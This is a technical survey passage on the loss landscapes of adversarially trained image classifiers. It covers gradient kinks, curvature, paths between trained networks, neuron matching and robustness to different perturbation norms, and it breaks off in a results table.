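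For a smooth function, the difference between the gradients shrinks to zero as the two networks approach each other. The term $2\varepsilon L$ doesn't shrink, so the inequality allows the gradient to jump between arbitrarily close networks, up to a size proportional to the attack budget $\varepsilon$. For networks with ReLU activation, which has its own kink at zero, Liu and colleagues add two constants that don't depend on $\varepsilon$.

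However, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) object in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* that the inequality only gives an upper limit, which allows a jump but doesn't prove that there is one. If the worst image moves by at most $C$ times the change in the weights, the second term becomes $CL\,\|w_1-w_2\|$, which vanishes as $w_1$ approaches $w_2$, and the robust loss is smooth. Liu and colleagues do state separately that kinks arise only where the worst image changes abruptly, and their one-weight model contains such a kink. The proposition doesn't show how often deep networks meet such points.

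Kanai and colleagues show that the smoothness of the robust loss depends on how the budget limits the attacker. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the worst perturbation for a linear classifier lies on a sphere and turns gradually as the weights change, so the robust loss is smooth except where all the weights are zero. If the budget limits each pixel separately, as in most image experiments, the worst perturbation is at a corner of a cube. When a weight changes sign, the perturbation jumps to another corner, a distance of $2\varepsilon$ away. For deep networks, they can prove local smoothness with the Euclidean limit, under some conditions, but not with the pixel limit when the worst image lies on the edge of the permitted range.

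Their analysis also implies that making a network more robust by flattening the loss with respect to the image can make the loss surface over the weights less smooth. If the loss is nearly flat around the worst image, a small change in the weights can move that image a long way, and the gradient with respect to the weights then changes quickly.

The kinks in the robust loss can only bend upwards, like the bottom of a V, because a maximum of smooth functions never bends sharply downwards. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) is one of several works that use this fact. It states that the robust loss remains weakly convex if the clean loss is smooth, which means that adding a steep enough bowl makes it convex. The attack can therefore put creases only in the valleys of the loss surface, and the top of any barrier in robust loss is at least as rounded as $\beta$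 requires, whatever the budget.

Later theory has used the extra term mainly to study overfitting. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) calls a function with such a term "approximately smooth" and uses this property to bound the gap between training and test loss. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) derives another bound that grows with the attack budget through the same $2\varepsilon L$ term.

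### Slow starts and restless endings

Liu and colleagues followed the first 2,000 training steps of their CIFAR-10 networks. With a larger attack budget, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved away from their random initialization more slowly, and the robust training error took longer to fall. In narrow networks with large budgets, training sometimes failed entirely because every neuron in some layer had stopped responding to any training image. Later layers then produced the same output for every input, and no gradient reached the earlier ones.

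Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found the same difficulty on MNIST a few months earlier. From random starting weights, adversarial training with a budget above about 0.35 barely reduced the robust training loss. But when they took a network trained at 0.3 and continued training at 0.4 for only five passes through the data, it classified 90% of test digits correctly under attack at 0.4, compared with 15% for a network trained only at 0.3. Good solutions for the larger budget evidently existed, but the random start kept training from reaching them, and starting from a standard network didn't help either.

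Liu and colleagues trained LeNets at 0.4 from random weights, so the failure isn't universal. They used a tenth of Shaeiri and colleagues' usual learning rate, although Shaeiri and colleagues report that changing it made little difference.

At the end of training the pattern reverses. Over the last 2,000 steps, the gradient of the standard CIFAR-10 network was almost zero, while the gradients of the robust networks stayed well above zero and were larger for larger budgets. Kinks can cause this. In the one-weight model with $\varepsilon = 1.2$, suppose gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 reaches a point just to the right of the minimum. The slope of 1.1 moves $\theta$ about 0.011 to the left. There the slope is −0.1, so $\theta$ moves back by 0.001 per step, crosses zero after about eleven steps and then jumps left again. The gradient never approaches zero, even though $\theta$ stays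 close to the best value.

Liu and colleagues also give a theorem about these gradients, but it is weaker than they describe. According to the theorem, the probability that the gradient is longer than $\gamma\varepsilon L$ is less than $4/(\gamma^2-2\gamma+4)$. The last step of the proof contains an error, and the line before it gives $4/(\gamma-2)^2$, which is uninformative unless $\gamma$ exceeds 4. Either bound only limits how often large gradients occur, so the evidence that they do occur has to come from the measurements.

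In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) give a stronger proof for a simpler model, logistic regression. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, gradient descent with any constant step size eventually reaches a point after which the loss never rises again. But Feng and Paudice construct data for which the robust loss rises infinitely often. The data consist of one example with one strong feature and very many features smaller than the attack budget. The weights on these weak features keep crossing zero, where the robust loss has a kink, much as $\theta$ does above.

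### Curvature grows with the budget

Liu and colleagues measured sharpness by computing the 20 largest eigenvalues of the weight Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the robust loss with respect to the weights. They used power iteration, as Zhao and colleagues did for the input Hessian. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained with larger budgets had larger eigenvalues, so the robust loss rises faster around a network trained against a stronger attack.

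These eigenvalues leave out part of the curvature. Feng and Paudice point out that sharpness studies of adversarial training, including this one, hold the altered images fixed when they compute the Hessian, because following the attack as the weights change would take too much computation. The comparison with standard networks probably still holds. With a perfect attacker, the robust loss equals the fixed-image loss at the trained weights and is at least as high everywhere else, so it must curve upwards at least as strongly at those weights. A standard network has an attack budget of zero, so its eigenvalues leave nothing out. A full calculation could therefore only widen the gap between a standard and a robust network, though it might change which of two robust networks is sharper.

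A more serious concern is that the larger eigenvalues may merely reflect a larger overall loss. To check this, Liu and colleagues divided them by the average robust loss at randomly chosen weights. On CIFAR-10, that average was 2.3034 without an attack and 2.3071 at 8/255. Both are almost equal to the loss from guessing among ten classes, so the division changes the comparison by less than 0.2%. It does not account for the loss at the trained weights, which does differ between networks trained with different attack budgets.

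Some of the increase may come from the model's lower confidence on attacked examples. Liu and colleagues prove that in two-class logistic regression the curvature grows with the budget in every direction, if the size of the weights is fixed and the model still classifies every attacked example correctly. An example contributes curvature in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the wrong class. If an attack reduces an example's score in favour of the right class from 4 to 2, $p$ rises from 0.018 to 0.119, and $p(1-p)$ rises from about 0.018 to 0.105. The curvature becomes about six times as large with the same weights and without a kink.

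Liu and colleagues tested the role of the changing attack more directly. They moved a trained network's weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, attacked both versions, and measured the cosine similarity between the two perturbations of each training image. The perturbations were nearly the same and the robust error didn't change when the weights moved along a random direction, but the perturbations differed much more and the robust error rose steeply along the direction of greatest curvature.

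This fits the idea that sudden switches of the worst image cause the roughness, but doesn't prove it. The two versions of the network are a finite distance apart, so a perturbation that turns quickly but smoothly would give the same result as one that jumps. Networks that make quite different errors will also generally have different weak points anyway.

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied attackers who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. On CIFAR-10, the ten largest eigenvalues again grew with the strength of the attack, here the number of pixels the attacker could change. Even with a limit of one pixel, they were larger than for networks trained against three more common kinds of attack. An attacker limited in this way can switch to an entirely different pixel, so two worst-case images can lie far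 apart. But the networks compared across attack types were also trained by different methods, so the type of attack may not fully explain the difference in eigenvalues.

The trend is also not settled for every training method. Feng and Paudice found that sharpness fell during the later part of adversarial training when each step used the whole training set.

### Paths between networks at different budgets

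In an appendix, Liu and colleagues joined pairs of networks trained separately with the same budget. For MNIST they used the quadratic Bezier curve of Garipov and colleagues. For CIFAR-10 they used a curve of order four, which has three movable points instead of one:

$$w(t) = (1-t)^4 w_A + 4t(1-t)^3 c_1 + 6t^2(1-t)^2 c_2 + 4t^3(1-t)\,c_3 + t^4 w_B$$

Halfway along this curve, the two endpoints together contribute only one eighth of the weights, compared with one half on the quadratic curve, so fitting can change the middle far more. Liu and colleagues fitted each curve to the robust loss at the budget used for its endpoints. They recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics for every network they tested.

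Liu and colleagues easily found curves along which training loss and test error stayed flat when there was no attack or the attack budget was small, but the curves were no longer flat at larger budgets. They conclude that robust networks are less well connected than standard ones, and that a path between them has to cross worse regions. They plot the curves but don't state the height of any barrier.

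Both endpoints had the same training, so the choice of baseline matters little here. The weak point is the path search, because fitting a curve to the robust loss is itself adversarial training. Liu and colleagues' other experiments show that such training starts slowly and converges poorly when the budget is large. A bump on the fitted curve may therefore mean that the fitting failed to find an existing flat path. Like Zhao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues didn't match the neurons of the two networks first.

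Liu and colleagues' finding of bumps on CIFAR-10 seems to conflict with that of Zhao and colleagues, who found no barrier on robust-trained curves between two robust VGG networks at 8/255. Zhao and colleagues' curves had only one movable point, so a lack of flexibility can't explain the bumps. The architecture may explain them, or the two groups may have seen similar curves and described them differently, since neither defined how much variation still counts as flat.

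Comparing budgets in this way also changes both the networks and the loss used to evaluate them, because both depend on $\varepsilon$. Testing every path at several budgets could separate the two effects. Shaeiri and colleagues did this on a small scale. They followed the straight line from an MNIST network trained at 0.3 to the network obtained by training it further at a larger budget. The robust loss at 0.3 stayed low along the whole line and fell slightly, while the robust loss at the larger budget fell along a roughly convex curve. Along the straight line from random weights to a trained network, the loss was also roughly convex for small budgets, but not for large ones.

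So a network can move to a larger budget without crossing a barrier, at least on MNIST and when the second network continues the training of the first. Liu and colleagues trained their pairs independently, so the two results are compatible.

Weak attacks are especially misleading at large budgets. Shaeiri and colleagues obtained an MNIST network that seemed to keep 80% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image uniformly grey and no classifier should beat guessing. A longer attack with smaller steps cut this to 30%, and another variant cut it to between 14% and 20%. Liu and colleagues' LeNet shows a milder form of the problem at a budget of 0.4. Its error was 8.6% under PGD but 19.6% under Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack was weaker than PGD, so the comparison gives no sign that PGD underestimated the error there.

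### Raising the budget gradually

If a large budget mainly obstructs the start of training, one remedy is to begin with a small one. Liu and colleagues start at $\varepsilon = 0$, raise the budget to its target linearly or along a cosine curve, and then hold it constant. On MNIST, this schedule allowed a wider range of learning rates. Very narrow LeNets that failed to train at a constant budget of 0.4 also trained successfully with it, so robust solutions existed for these small networks too.

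The table gives their results for a constant and a linearly rising budget. The robust errors come from 100 steps of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically.

| Network and target budget | Budget during training | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST, 0.4 | Constant | 1.56% | 15.18% |
| LeNet, MNIST, 0.4 | Rising | 1.06% | 13.91% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Constant | 28.25% | 58.18% |
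| VGG, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Rising | 23.56% | 57.74% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Constant | 18.62% | 57.26% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Rising | 18.55% | 55.69% |

The VGG network's clean error falls the most, while the robust errors fall by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also tried restarting the schedule twice during training and combining the predictions of the three resulting networks. This lowered ResNet-18's robust error to 49.73%, but nearly all of that improvement came from combining networks, since the same combination with a constant budget reached 50.29%.

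An independent test on CIFAR-10 found no clear benefit from gradually raising the attack budget. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), Pang, Yang and colleagues raised it from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. Their ResNet-18 had 53.27% to 53.65% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 53.58% when the budget was constant.

The baselines may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' constant-budget ResNet-18, which was half the usual width, kept only 45.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD. They tested the network at the end of training, whereas Pang and colleagues kept the most robust network from the whole run. Robust loss on test images often rises late in adversarial training even as it falls on training images, so a schedule that delays this rise would help the final network more than the most robust one. Shaeiri and colleagues also had mixed results with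 schedules. Gradually increasing the budget gave 91% accuracy at 0.4 on MNIST, but none of the schedules they tried worked well on CIFAR-10.

Other remedies act on the roughness itself. Kanai and colleagues used EntropySGD, which replaces the loss at each point with a kind of average over nearby weights, and proved that this removes the kinks. It raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 49.2%. Zhong and colleagues mixed the clean loss into the robust loss, which reduces the part of the possible gradient jump that comes from the changing attack. For networks trained with a one-step version of their few-pixel attack, this alone raised robust accuracy from 0% to 2.6%. Replacing the fixed labels with averages of the network's earlier predictions raised it to 29.3%, although in their theory such soft labels don't change the limit on gradient jumps.

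## Matching neurons before joining two networks

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues reordered neurons before fitting their curves, so part of each barrier they measured could come from neuron order.

Two hidden neurons are enough to show how large the effect can be. Suppose network A has the weights

$$W_1^A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2^A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

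and its hidden neurons turn negative values into zero. It computes $\max(x_1,0) - \max(x_2,0)$. Network B has learned almost the same function, but with its two neurons in the opposite order:

$$W_1^B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.2 \\ 0.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2^B = \begin{pmatrix} -0.9 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 0), A gives 1 and B gives 0.99. The network halfway between them has second-layer weights (0.05, 0.05) and gives about 0.05, so it has lost the function almost completely. Now swap B's neurons, which means swapping the rows of $W_1^B$ and the columns of $W_2^B$:

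$$PW_1^B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2^B P^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & -0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

B still computes exactly what it did before, but the midpoint network now gives 0.9975.

A curve can often get round such an obstacle, but *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* proves that this isn't always possible in networks without activation functions. The proof uses two square weight matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, whose product must equal some invertible matrix $M$ for the loss to be zero. If $W_1$ has a positive determinant in one solution and a negative one in another, every continuous path between them passes through a point where the determinant is zero. The product can't equal $M$ there, so the loss is above zero. Swapping two neurons in one of the solutions flips the sign of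 the determinant, and a path of zero loss then exists. The barrier in this special case therefore comes from the order of the neurons alone.

### Finding the right order

Tatro and colleagues match neurons by what they respond to. They run the same training images through both networks and record each neuron's output after the activation function. In a convolutional layer, they treat a whole channel as one neuron. Layer by layer, they compute the correlation between every neuron of A and every neuron of B, and then look for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation:

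$$P_l = \arg\max_{P} \sum_i \operatorname{corr}\big(X^A_{l,i},\, X^B_{l,P(i)}\big)$$

Matching neurons is an assignment problem, like giving each of $n$ workers one of $n$ jobs. Choosing the most correlated pair first can give a lower total correlation than another pairing would. Suppose A's first neuron has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with B's two neurons, and A's second neuron has 0.8 and 0.1. Choosing the pair with 0.9 leaves a pair with 0.1, for a total of 1.0, while the other pairing gives 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm always finds a pairing with the highest total, in time that grows with the cube of the layer's width.

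They then reorder that layer of B, and the next layer's incoming weights with it, as in the two-neuron example.

In a ResNet, a skip connection adds the signals of one layer to those of a later one, neuron by neuron, so both layers must have the same neuron order. Tatro and colleagues average the correlation tables of all layers tied together in this way and solve one assignment problem for the group. They then reorder B and fit a quadratic Bezier curve from A to B in the usual way. The matching adds little computation, and on CIFAR-100 it gave the same order with 2,500 images as with 10,000.

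The order that best matches the neurons may not be the best one for the curve, so Tatro and colleagues also alternated between optimising the order and optimising the curve. This changed the results very little when they started from the matched order. When they started from the original order, it improved the curve, but not to the level reached by simple matching. The matched order therefore seems close to a local optimum, though one of the many other possible orders may be better.

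They also offer a theorem in support of matching, but it compares only upper limits on the average loss. It proves that the limit for the matched curve is no higher than the limit for the unmatched curve, so the matched curve could still have the higher loss. The theorem also covers a different matching method, which minimises the distance between signals before the activation function. In their tests, that method worked less well than matching by correlation.

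Other methods compare weights and need no images. The best-known one, weight matching from *Git Re-Basin*, reorders B's neurons so that its weights are as close as possible to A's. Each layer's weights depend on the order of the neurons in that layer and the one before it, so the layers can't be matched independently. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports slightly higher barriers after matching weights than after matching activations. The choice of similarity measure for activations made hardly any difference.

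### Standard pairs

On standard networks, matching removed most of the drop in accuracy along the curve. Tatro and colleagues used three architectures, TinyTen (a narrow ten-layer network), ResNet32, and the much wider GoogLeNet. The table gives their clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over three pairs of networks.

| Network | Weights | Endpoints | Lowest on unmatched curve | Lowest on matched curve |
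|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyTen | 0.09 million | 58.1% | 53.2% | 57.7% |
| ResNet32 | 0.47 million | 67.1% | 64.7% | 66.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.24 million | 73.2% | 69.8% | 72.9% |

The unmatched curves fall 2.4 to 4.9 percentage points below the endpoints, and the matched ones fall at most half a point. Tatro and colleagues say that small networks gain most from matching. This holds for the average accuracy along the curve, which rises by 2.7 points for TinyTen and 0.3 for GoogLeNet. But the barrier depends on the lowest point, where GoogLeNet gains more than the smaller ResNet32.

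Fitting the curve evidently does some of the matching by itself. Even when the endpoints had their neurons in different orders, the neurons at the middle of the fitted curve mostly lined up with those of the endpoints. But this takes extra training, and the matched TinyTen curve needed 100 fewer passes through the data to reach the training accuracy at which the unmatched curve leveled off.

### Robust pairs on CIFAR-100

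Tatro and colleagues then joined pairs of adversarially trained networks, again on CIFAR-100. They fitted the connecting curves to the robust loss, following the training scheme of Zhao and colleagues.

Without matching, clean and robust accuracy both dropped along the curve. Matching removed or greatly reduced the drop in clean accuracy and made the drop in robust accuracy much smaller. Tatro and colleagues conclude that the barrier between robust networks is mostly an artefact of neuron order. They plot the barriers but don't report their heights, so they don't quantify how much of the barrier comes from neuron order.

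With ResNet32, the network at the middle of the matched curve had 5.3 points higher clean accuracy and 1.3 points higher robust accuracy than the endpoints. TinyTen's midpoint also improved on both. Tatro and colleagues suggest that this could help to overcome the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But the comparison is with other robust networks and not with a standard one, so the result may only show that the endpoints were not the best robust networks their architecture allowed. The midpoint also received additional adversarial training while the curve was fitted. This can't fully explain the improvement, because the unmatched TinyTen curve had the same additional training and contained no network better than its endpoints.

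The GoogLeNet results were harder to interpret. When Tatro and colleagues fitted its curves for the full period, the networks on them overfitted the training images, as large networks often do in adversarial training. The researchers therefore stopped after roughly 20 passes through the data. Both curves then had somewhat better networks near their ends, but only the matched curve had no drop in robust accuracy.

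Matched standard networks show a smaller version of the same improvement without any curve fitting. Kiss and colleagues call it BUMP, for "Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak", although this peak in accuracy lies near the ends of the straight line between the networks. They trained 100 ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths, formed 50 pairs and matched the neurons in each pair by their weights. At 16 times the normal width, moving a tenth of the way towards the other network raised test accuracy by 0.18 points on average, whereas the same move without matching lowered it by 0.07 points. Moving in a random direction made no difference, so a small disturbance of the weights does not by itself explain the gain.

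The gain on the robust ResNet32 curve is about thirty times as large, and most of it probably has another cause. But Kiss and colleagues also found much larger gains, of about 1.5 points, after they deleted 95% of the weights and accuracy fell to about 75%. Networks with more room for improvement, such as robust ones, may benefit more from a matched partner, but Kiss and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks.

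### Do robust pairs have a barrier without matching?

Tatro and colleagues say the barrier on their unmatched curves confirms the one Zhao and colleagues found. The two papers share two authors, but their results conflict. Zhao and colleagues found a barrier between robust networks only on curves trained on clean data, whereas Tatro and colleagues found one on curves fitted to the robust loss. Liu and colleagues found curves that were flat only for small attack budgets.

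| | Zhao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Tatro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10 | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, also CIFAR-10 |
| Networks | VGG-16 | LeNet; ResNet-18 at half width | TinyTen, ResNet32, GoogLeNet |
| Budget | 8/255 | Up to 0.4 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | Training scheme of Zhao and colleagues |
| Movable points on the curve | 1 | 1 on MNIST, 3 on CIFAR-10 | 1 |
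| Unmatched robust pairs, curve fitted to robust loss | No barrier | Less flat as the budget grows | Barrier in clean and robust accuracy |

The attack budget can't explain much of this disagreement. Zhao et al. and Liu et al. both used 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and still disagree, and Tatro et al. presumably used the same budget. The number of movable points on the curve doesn't explain it either, since Zhao et al. and Tatro et al. used the same number and got opposite results.

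The dataset may explain part of the difference. Adversarial training works less well on CIFAR-100, and a curve made of poorly trained networks is likely to be uneven. This would not explain the disagreement on CIFAR-10.

Width fits the pattern better. VGG-16, the widest of these four networks, is the one without a barrier. It normally has up to 512 channels in a layer, twice as many as the slimmed-down ResNet-18 of Liu and colleagues, and TinyTen and ResNet32 are very small. GoogLeNet is an exception because it is large but had a barrier without matching. It is a weak counterexample, since it was trained briefly and on a different dataset, but it leaves the width explanation unsettled.

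The disagreement may also come from how each group decided that a curve was flat. Zhao and colleagues compared their nine interior points only with one another. If robustness fell sharply just after one endpoint, stayed level and recovered just before the other, all nine measurements would agree and the curve would seem flat. Tatro and colleagues compared networks on the curve with the endpoints, which would reveal the drop.

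Overfitting may explain the results of Tatro and colleagues, who judged their robust curves mainly by test accuracy. A curve can have a low robust loss on the training images along its whole length and still do badly on test images in the middle. Overfitting can't explain the bumps that Liu and colleagues found, because their curves became less flat in the training loss too. Nobody seems to have run all three set-ups on one pair of networks, with and without matching, which would settle most of these questions.

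### Width in place of reordering

Ito and colleagues found that two very wide standard networks can be averaged without reordering their neurons. This makes the problem easier, but it also changes what we can conclude when matching succeeds.

Their explanation starts from what happens when one averages two layers. Write $z_A$ and $z_B$ for the signals entering a layer in the two networks. If the averaged network receives the average of these signals, and one ignores the activation function, the layer produces

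$$\tfrac12(W_A + W_B)\cdot\tfrac12(z_A + z_B) = \tfrac14\big(W_A z_A + W_B z_B\big) + \tfrac14\big(W_A z_B + W_B z_A\big)$$

The first bracket is the sum of what each network would compute by itself. The second is interference, which comes from applying each network's weights to the other's signals. Matching makes the interference harmless by making $z_A$ and $z_B$ alike, so that $W_A z_B$ is close to $W_A z_A$. In very wide networks, the interference nearly vanishes instead, because each network uses only a few of the many available directions and its weights produce almost no output from the other network's signals.

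If the interference is zero in every layer, the averaged network produces the sum of the two networks' signals, halved at each layer. After ten layers, the sum is scaled by 1/1024. The averaged network predicts the same classes as averaging the two networks' outputs would, but its outputs are far too small, which explains why the loss barrier disappears only after rescaling.

The effect depends on how the networks were trained. With weaker weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the weights spread over more directions and the averaged networks no longer worked well. Adversarial training could also make the weights spread over more or fewer directions, so the result for standard networks may not carry over.

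For sufficiently wide networks, Ito and colleagues found smaller barriers without weight matching than with it in three of four comparisons. For a VGG-11 at 16 times its normal width, the averaged network was 1.3 points less accurate than the originals without matching and 7.0 points less accurate with it. For a ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, the drop was 2.7 points without matching and 5.1 with it. Each figure is an average of only three merges, whose results varied widely, so the ranking is uncertain. Randomly reordering the neurons before averaging also did no harm.

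Neuron order still matters, but the best order is not always the one that makes the two networks most similar. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) introduces two searches for orders that avoid interference in this second way. Both gave higher accuracy and lower loss than plain averaging in every setting tested.

Removing a barrier by matching doesn't show that the two networks differed only in the numbering of their neurons. They may have learned different things that interfere when averaged, and reordering the neurons may just reduce that interference. *Git Re-Basin* raises a related objection to the work of Entezari and colleagues, who found that barriers between separately trained networks looked statistically like barriers between shuffled copies of one network. The same result would appear if high barriers separated all of these networks,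 whatever the order of their neurons.

The adversarially trained networks in the path experiments are far narrower than 16 or 32 times the normal width. For networks of ordinary size, matching remains the better-tested remedy, at least for curves. On straight lines it often leaves a sizeable barrier, and Kiss and colleagues report that barriers between ResNet-20s at one and two times the normal width stay large even after matching.

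### Merged standard networks under attack

When two standard networks are matched and averaged, the merged network can differ from them in robustness. Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, trained 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. They matched and averaged these in pairs, then repeatedly did the same with the merged networks. They attacked the resulting networks with FGSM, which changes the image in a single step along the sign of the gradient, and with DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest boundary between two classes.

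The merged networks were less accurate than the originals under attacks of strength below about 0.01 and more accurate under stronger ones. Both differences grew as more networks were merged. Networks trained with an ordinary L2 penalty on the weights did even better, except under the strongest attacks, where the most heavily merged networks matched them.

That comparison suggests a simple cause. Averaging two sets of weights that differ makes them smaller. If two sets have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, their average is 13% shorter. Franke and colleagues found that the total size of the weights fell almost linearly from stage to stage. A guaranteed limit on how fast the output can change with the input also fell. The second result adds less than it seems to, because shrinking all outputs by a constant factor lowers this limit without changing any prediction.

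The gain in robustness is therefore probably a side effect of smaller weights, and clean accuracy falls. The experiments give no reason to think that merging can replace adversarial training, particularly since both attacks are less demanding than PGD with many steps. Zhao and colleagues found a hill in robust loss between two standard networks, but after matching and straight averaging, the middle of the path can do better than the ends under a strong attack, at least in accuracy. Although the two experiments differ in architecture, attack and kind of path, the hill may not occur between all pairs of standard networks.

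Franke and colleagues also failed to reproduce the barrier-free merging reported in *Git Re-Basin*, although they used similar networks and an established reimplementation. Kiss and colleagues note that the original demonstration was limited to very wide networks with layer normalisation, a relative of batch normalisation that doesn't depend on stored averages. Such details evidently affect how completely matching removes a barrier.

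### The pair that nobody has matched

Searches of the preprint literature turn up no barrier measured between a standard and a robust network after matching.

Such a measurement would be informative because matching does not change the robust loss of either endpoint. The difference between those losses makes the barrier that Zhao and colleagues reported hard to interpret, but it could not explain a lower curve after matching. If the curve stayed as high as before, neuron order would become a less likely explanation for the barrier, and a real difference between standard and robust solutions a more likely one.

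The results for pairs of robust networks suggest that matching would also help when joining a robust network to a standard one, but probably less. Matching helps only to the extent that the two networks have similar neurons, and adversarial training may produce neurons that respond to different features of an image. By the formula of Jordan and colleagues, the average of two matched neurons with a correlation of only 0.1 would keep 55% of the variance, compared with 70% at the more typical 0.4. The layer-by-layer correlations that Tatro and colleagues compute before fitting any curve would show how much a standard and a robust network have in common.

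The choice of images used to match neurons matters more for this pair than for others. Both networks work normally on clean images, but attacked images badly distort the standard network's activations, and the distortion depends on which network the attack was made against. A neuron order that suits clean images could therefore work poorly for the robust loss, so a negative result would need to be checked with both kinds of image.

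In the closest existing work, the networks don't need matching. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages the weights of robust networks that were all fine-tuned from a single robust network, so their neurons start out in the same order. Independently trained standard and robust networks have no such common start, and the missing experiment is to match their neurons before joining them. This would take fairly little work and compute, because Zhao et al. and Tatro et al. have both published their code, and matching adds little to the compute needed to fit a curve.

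## Joining networks that are robust to different attacks

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. Two networks trained against different attacks can therefore differ much like a standard and a robust network, because each has a low loss under its own attack and a high loss under the other's. Researchers have joined such pairs by fitting a curve between separately trained networks, and by averaging the weights of networks fine-tuned from the same robust network. One averaging experiment pairs a robust network with a copy fine-tuned on clean images, so it bears directly on whether clean and robust solutions can share a basin.

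### Three limits on an attack

Image attacks usually have an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel value. An ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes.

In an image with four pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, adding 0.1 to every value gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 0.2 in ℓ2 and 0.4 in ℓ1. Adding 0.4 to only one value gives a perturbation of size 0.4 in all three norms. An ℓ1 limit of 0.4 allows both changes, but an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows only the first.

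Common budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 12 for ℓ1. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255, which gives a total ℓ1 size of about 96, far over the ℓ1 budget. An ℓ1 attacker can turn four black pixels white, which changes each of their values by 32 times the ℓ∞ limit. Robustness to one attack therefore need not give robustness to the other. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated tool for testing robustness, compares ten models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. Their accuracy under the worst of several norms was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than under ℓ∞ alone, and the ℓ∞-trained models were weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

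Resistance to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks does help against ℓ2 attacks. For a linear classifier, the inputs that receive the correct label form a convex set. If that set contains every image the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attackers can reach, it also contains every mixture of those images. A theorem quoted by Wang, Li and Hero (2024), in *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks*, gives the largest ℓ2 perturbation that is then certain to be harmless:

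$$r_2 = \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \beta + \beta^2}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the fractional part of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$. With the budgets above, the ratio is 382.5 and $\beta$ is 0.5, so $r_2$ is about 0.61. Deep networks don't have convex decision regions in general, so the result is only a guide for them. It still explains why several methods train against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ and leave ℓ2 out.

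### A curve between separately trained networks

In a pilot test for *Exploring Diversified Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks via Robust Mode Connectivity*, Wang, Li and Liu (2023) trained two PreResNet110 networks (a 110-layer variant of ResNet) for 150 epochs each, one to resist ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 and the other to resist ℓ2 attacks of size 1. They then fitted a quadratic Bezier curve between the two networks for 50 epochs, using only clean images.

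Clean accuracy stayed high along the curve, but accuracy under both attacks was low and the loss under attack was high. Zhao and colleagues found a similar peak in robust loss along curves trained on clean data between two networks robust to the same attack. The two results are equally weak evidence of a real barrier.

The next step was to fit the curve to attacked images. For a set $I$ of norms, the movable point $c$ should minimise

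$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p\in I}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon_p} \ell(w(t); x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The fitting works as on any robust-trained path, except that the attack is multi steepest descent, which can also be used to train a single network. For each image in the batch, the attack starts from a perturbation of zero. From there it takes two separate steps that raise the loss, one under the ℓ∞ limit and one under the ℓ2 limit, and projects each result back into its permitted range. It keeps the result with the higher loss and continues from there. Wang, Li and Liu write their objective as a sum over the attacks, but their algorithm trains on the worse attack for each image, as in the formula above.

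The new curve contained networks that resist both attacks well. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for PreResNet110 under PGD, with budgets of 8/255, 1 and 12. The ℓ∞–ℓ1 curve comes from the later work of Wang, Li and Hero. "All three" counts only images the network classifies correctly under every attack.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ∞ only | 85.00% | 49.03% | 29.66% | 16.61% | (see below) |
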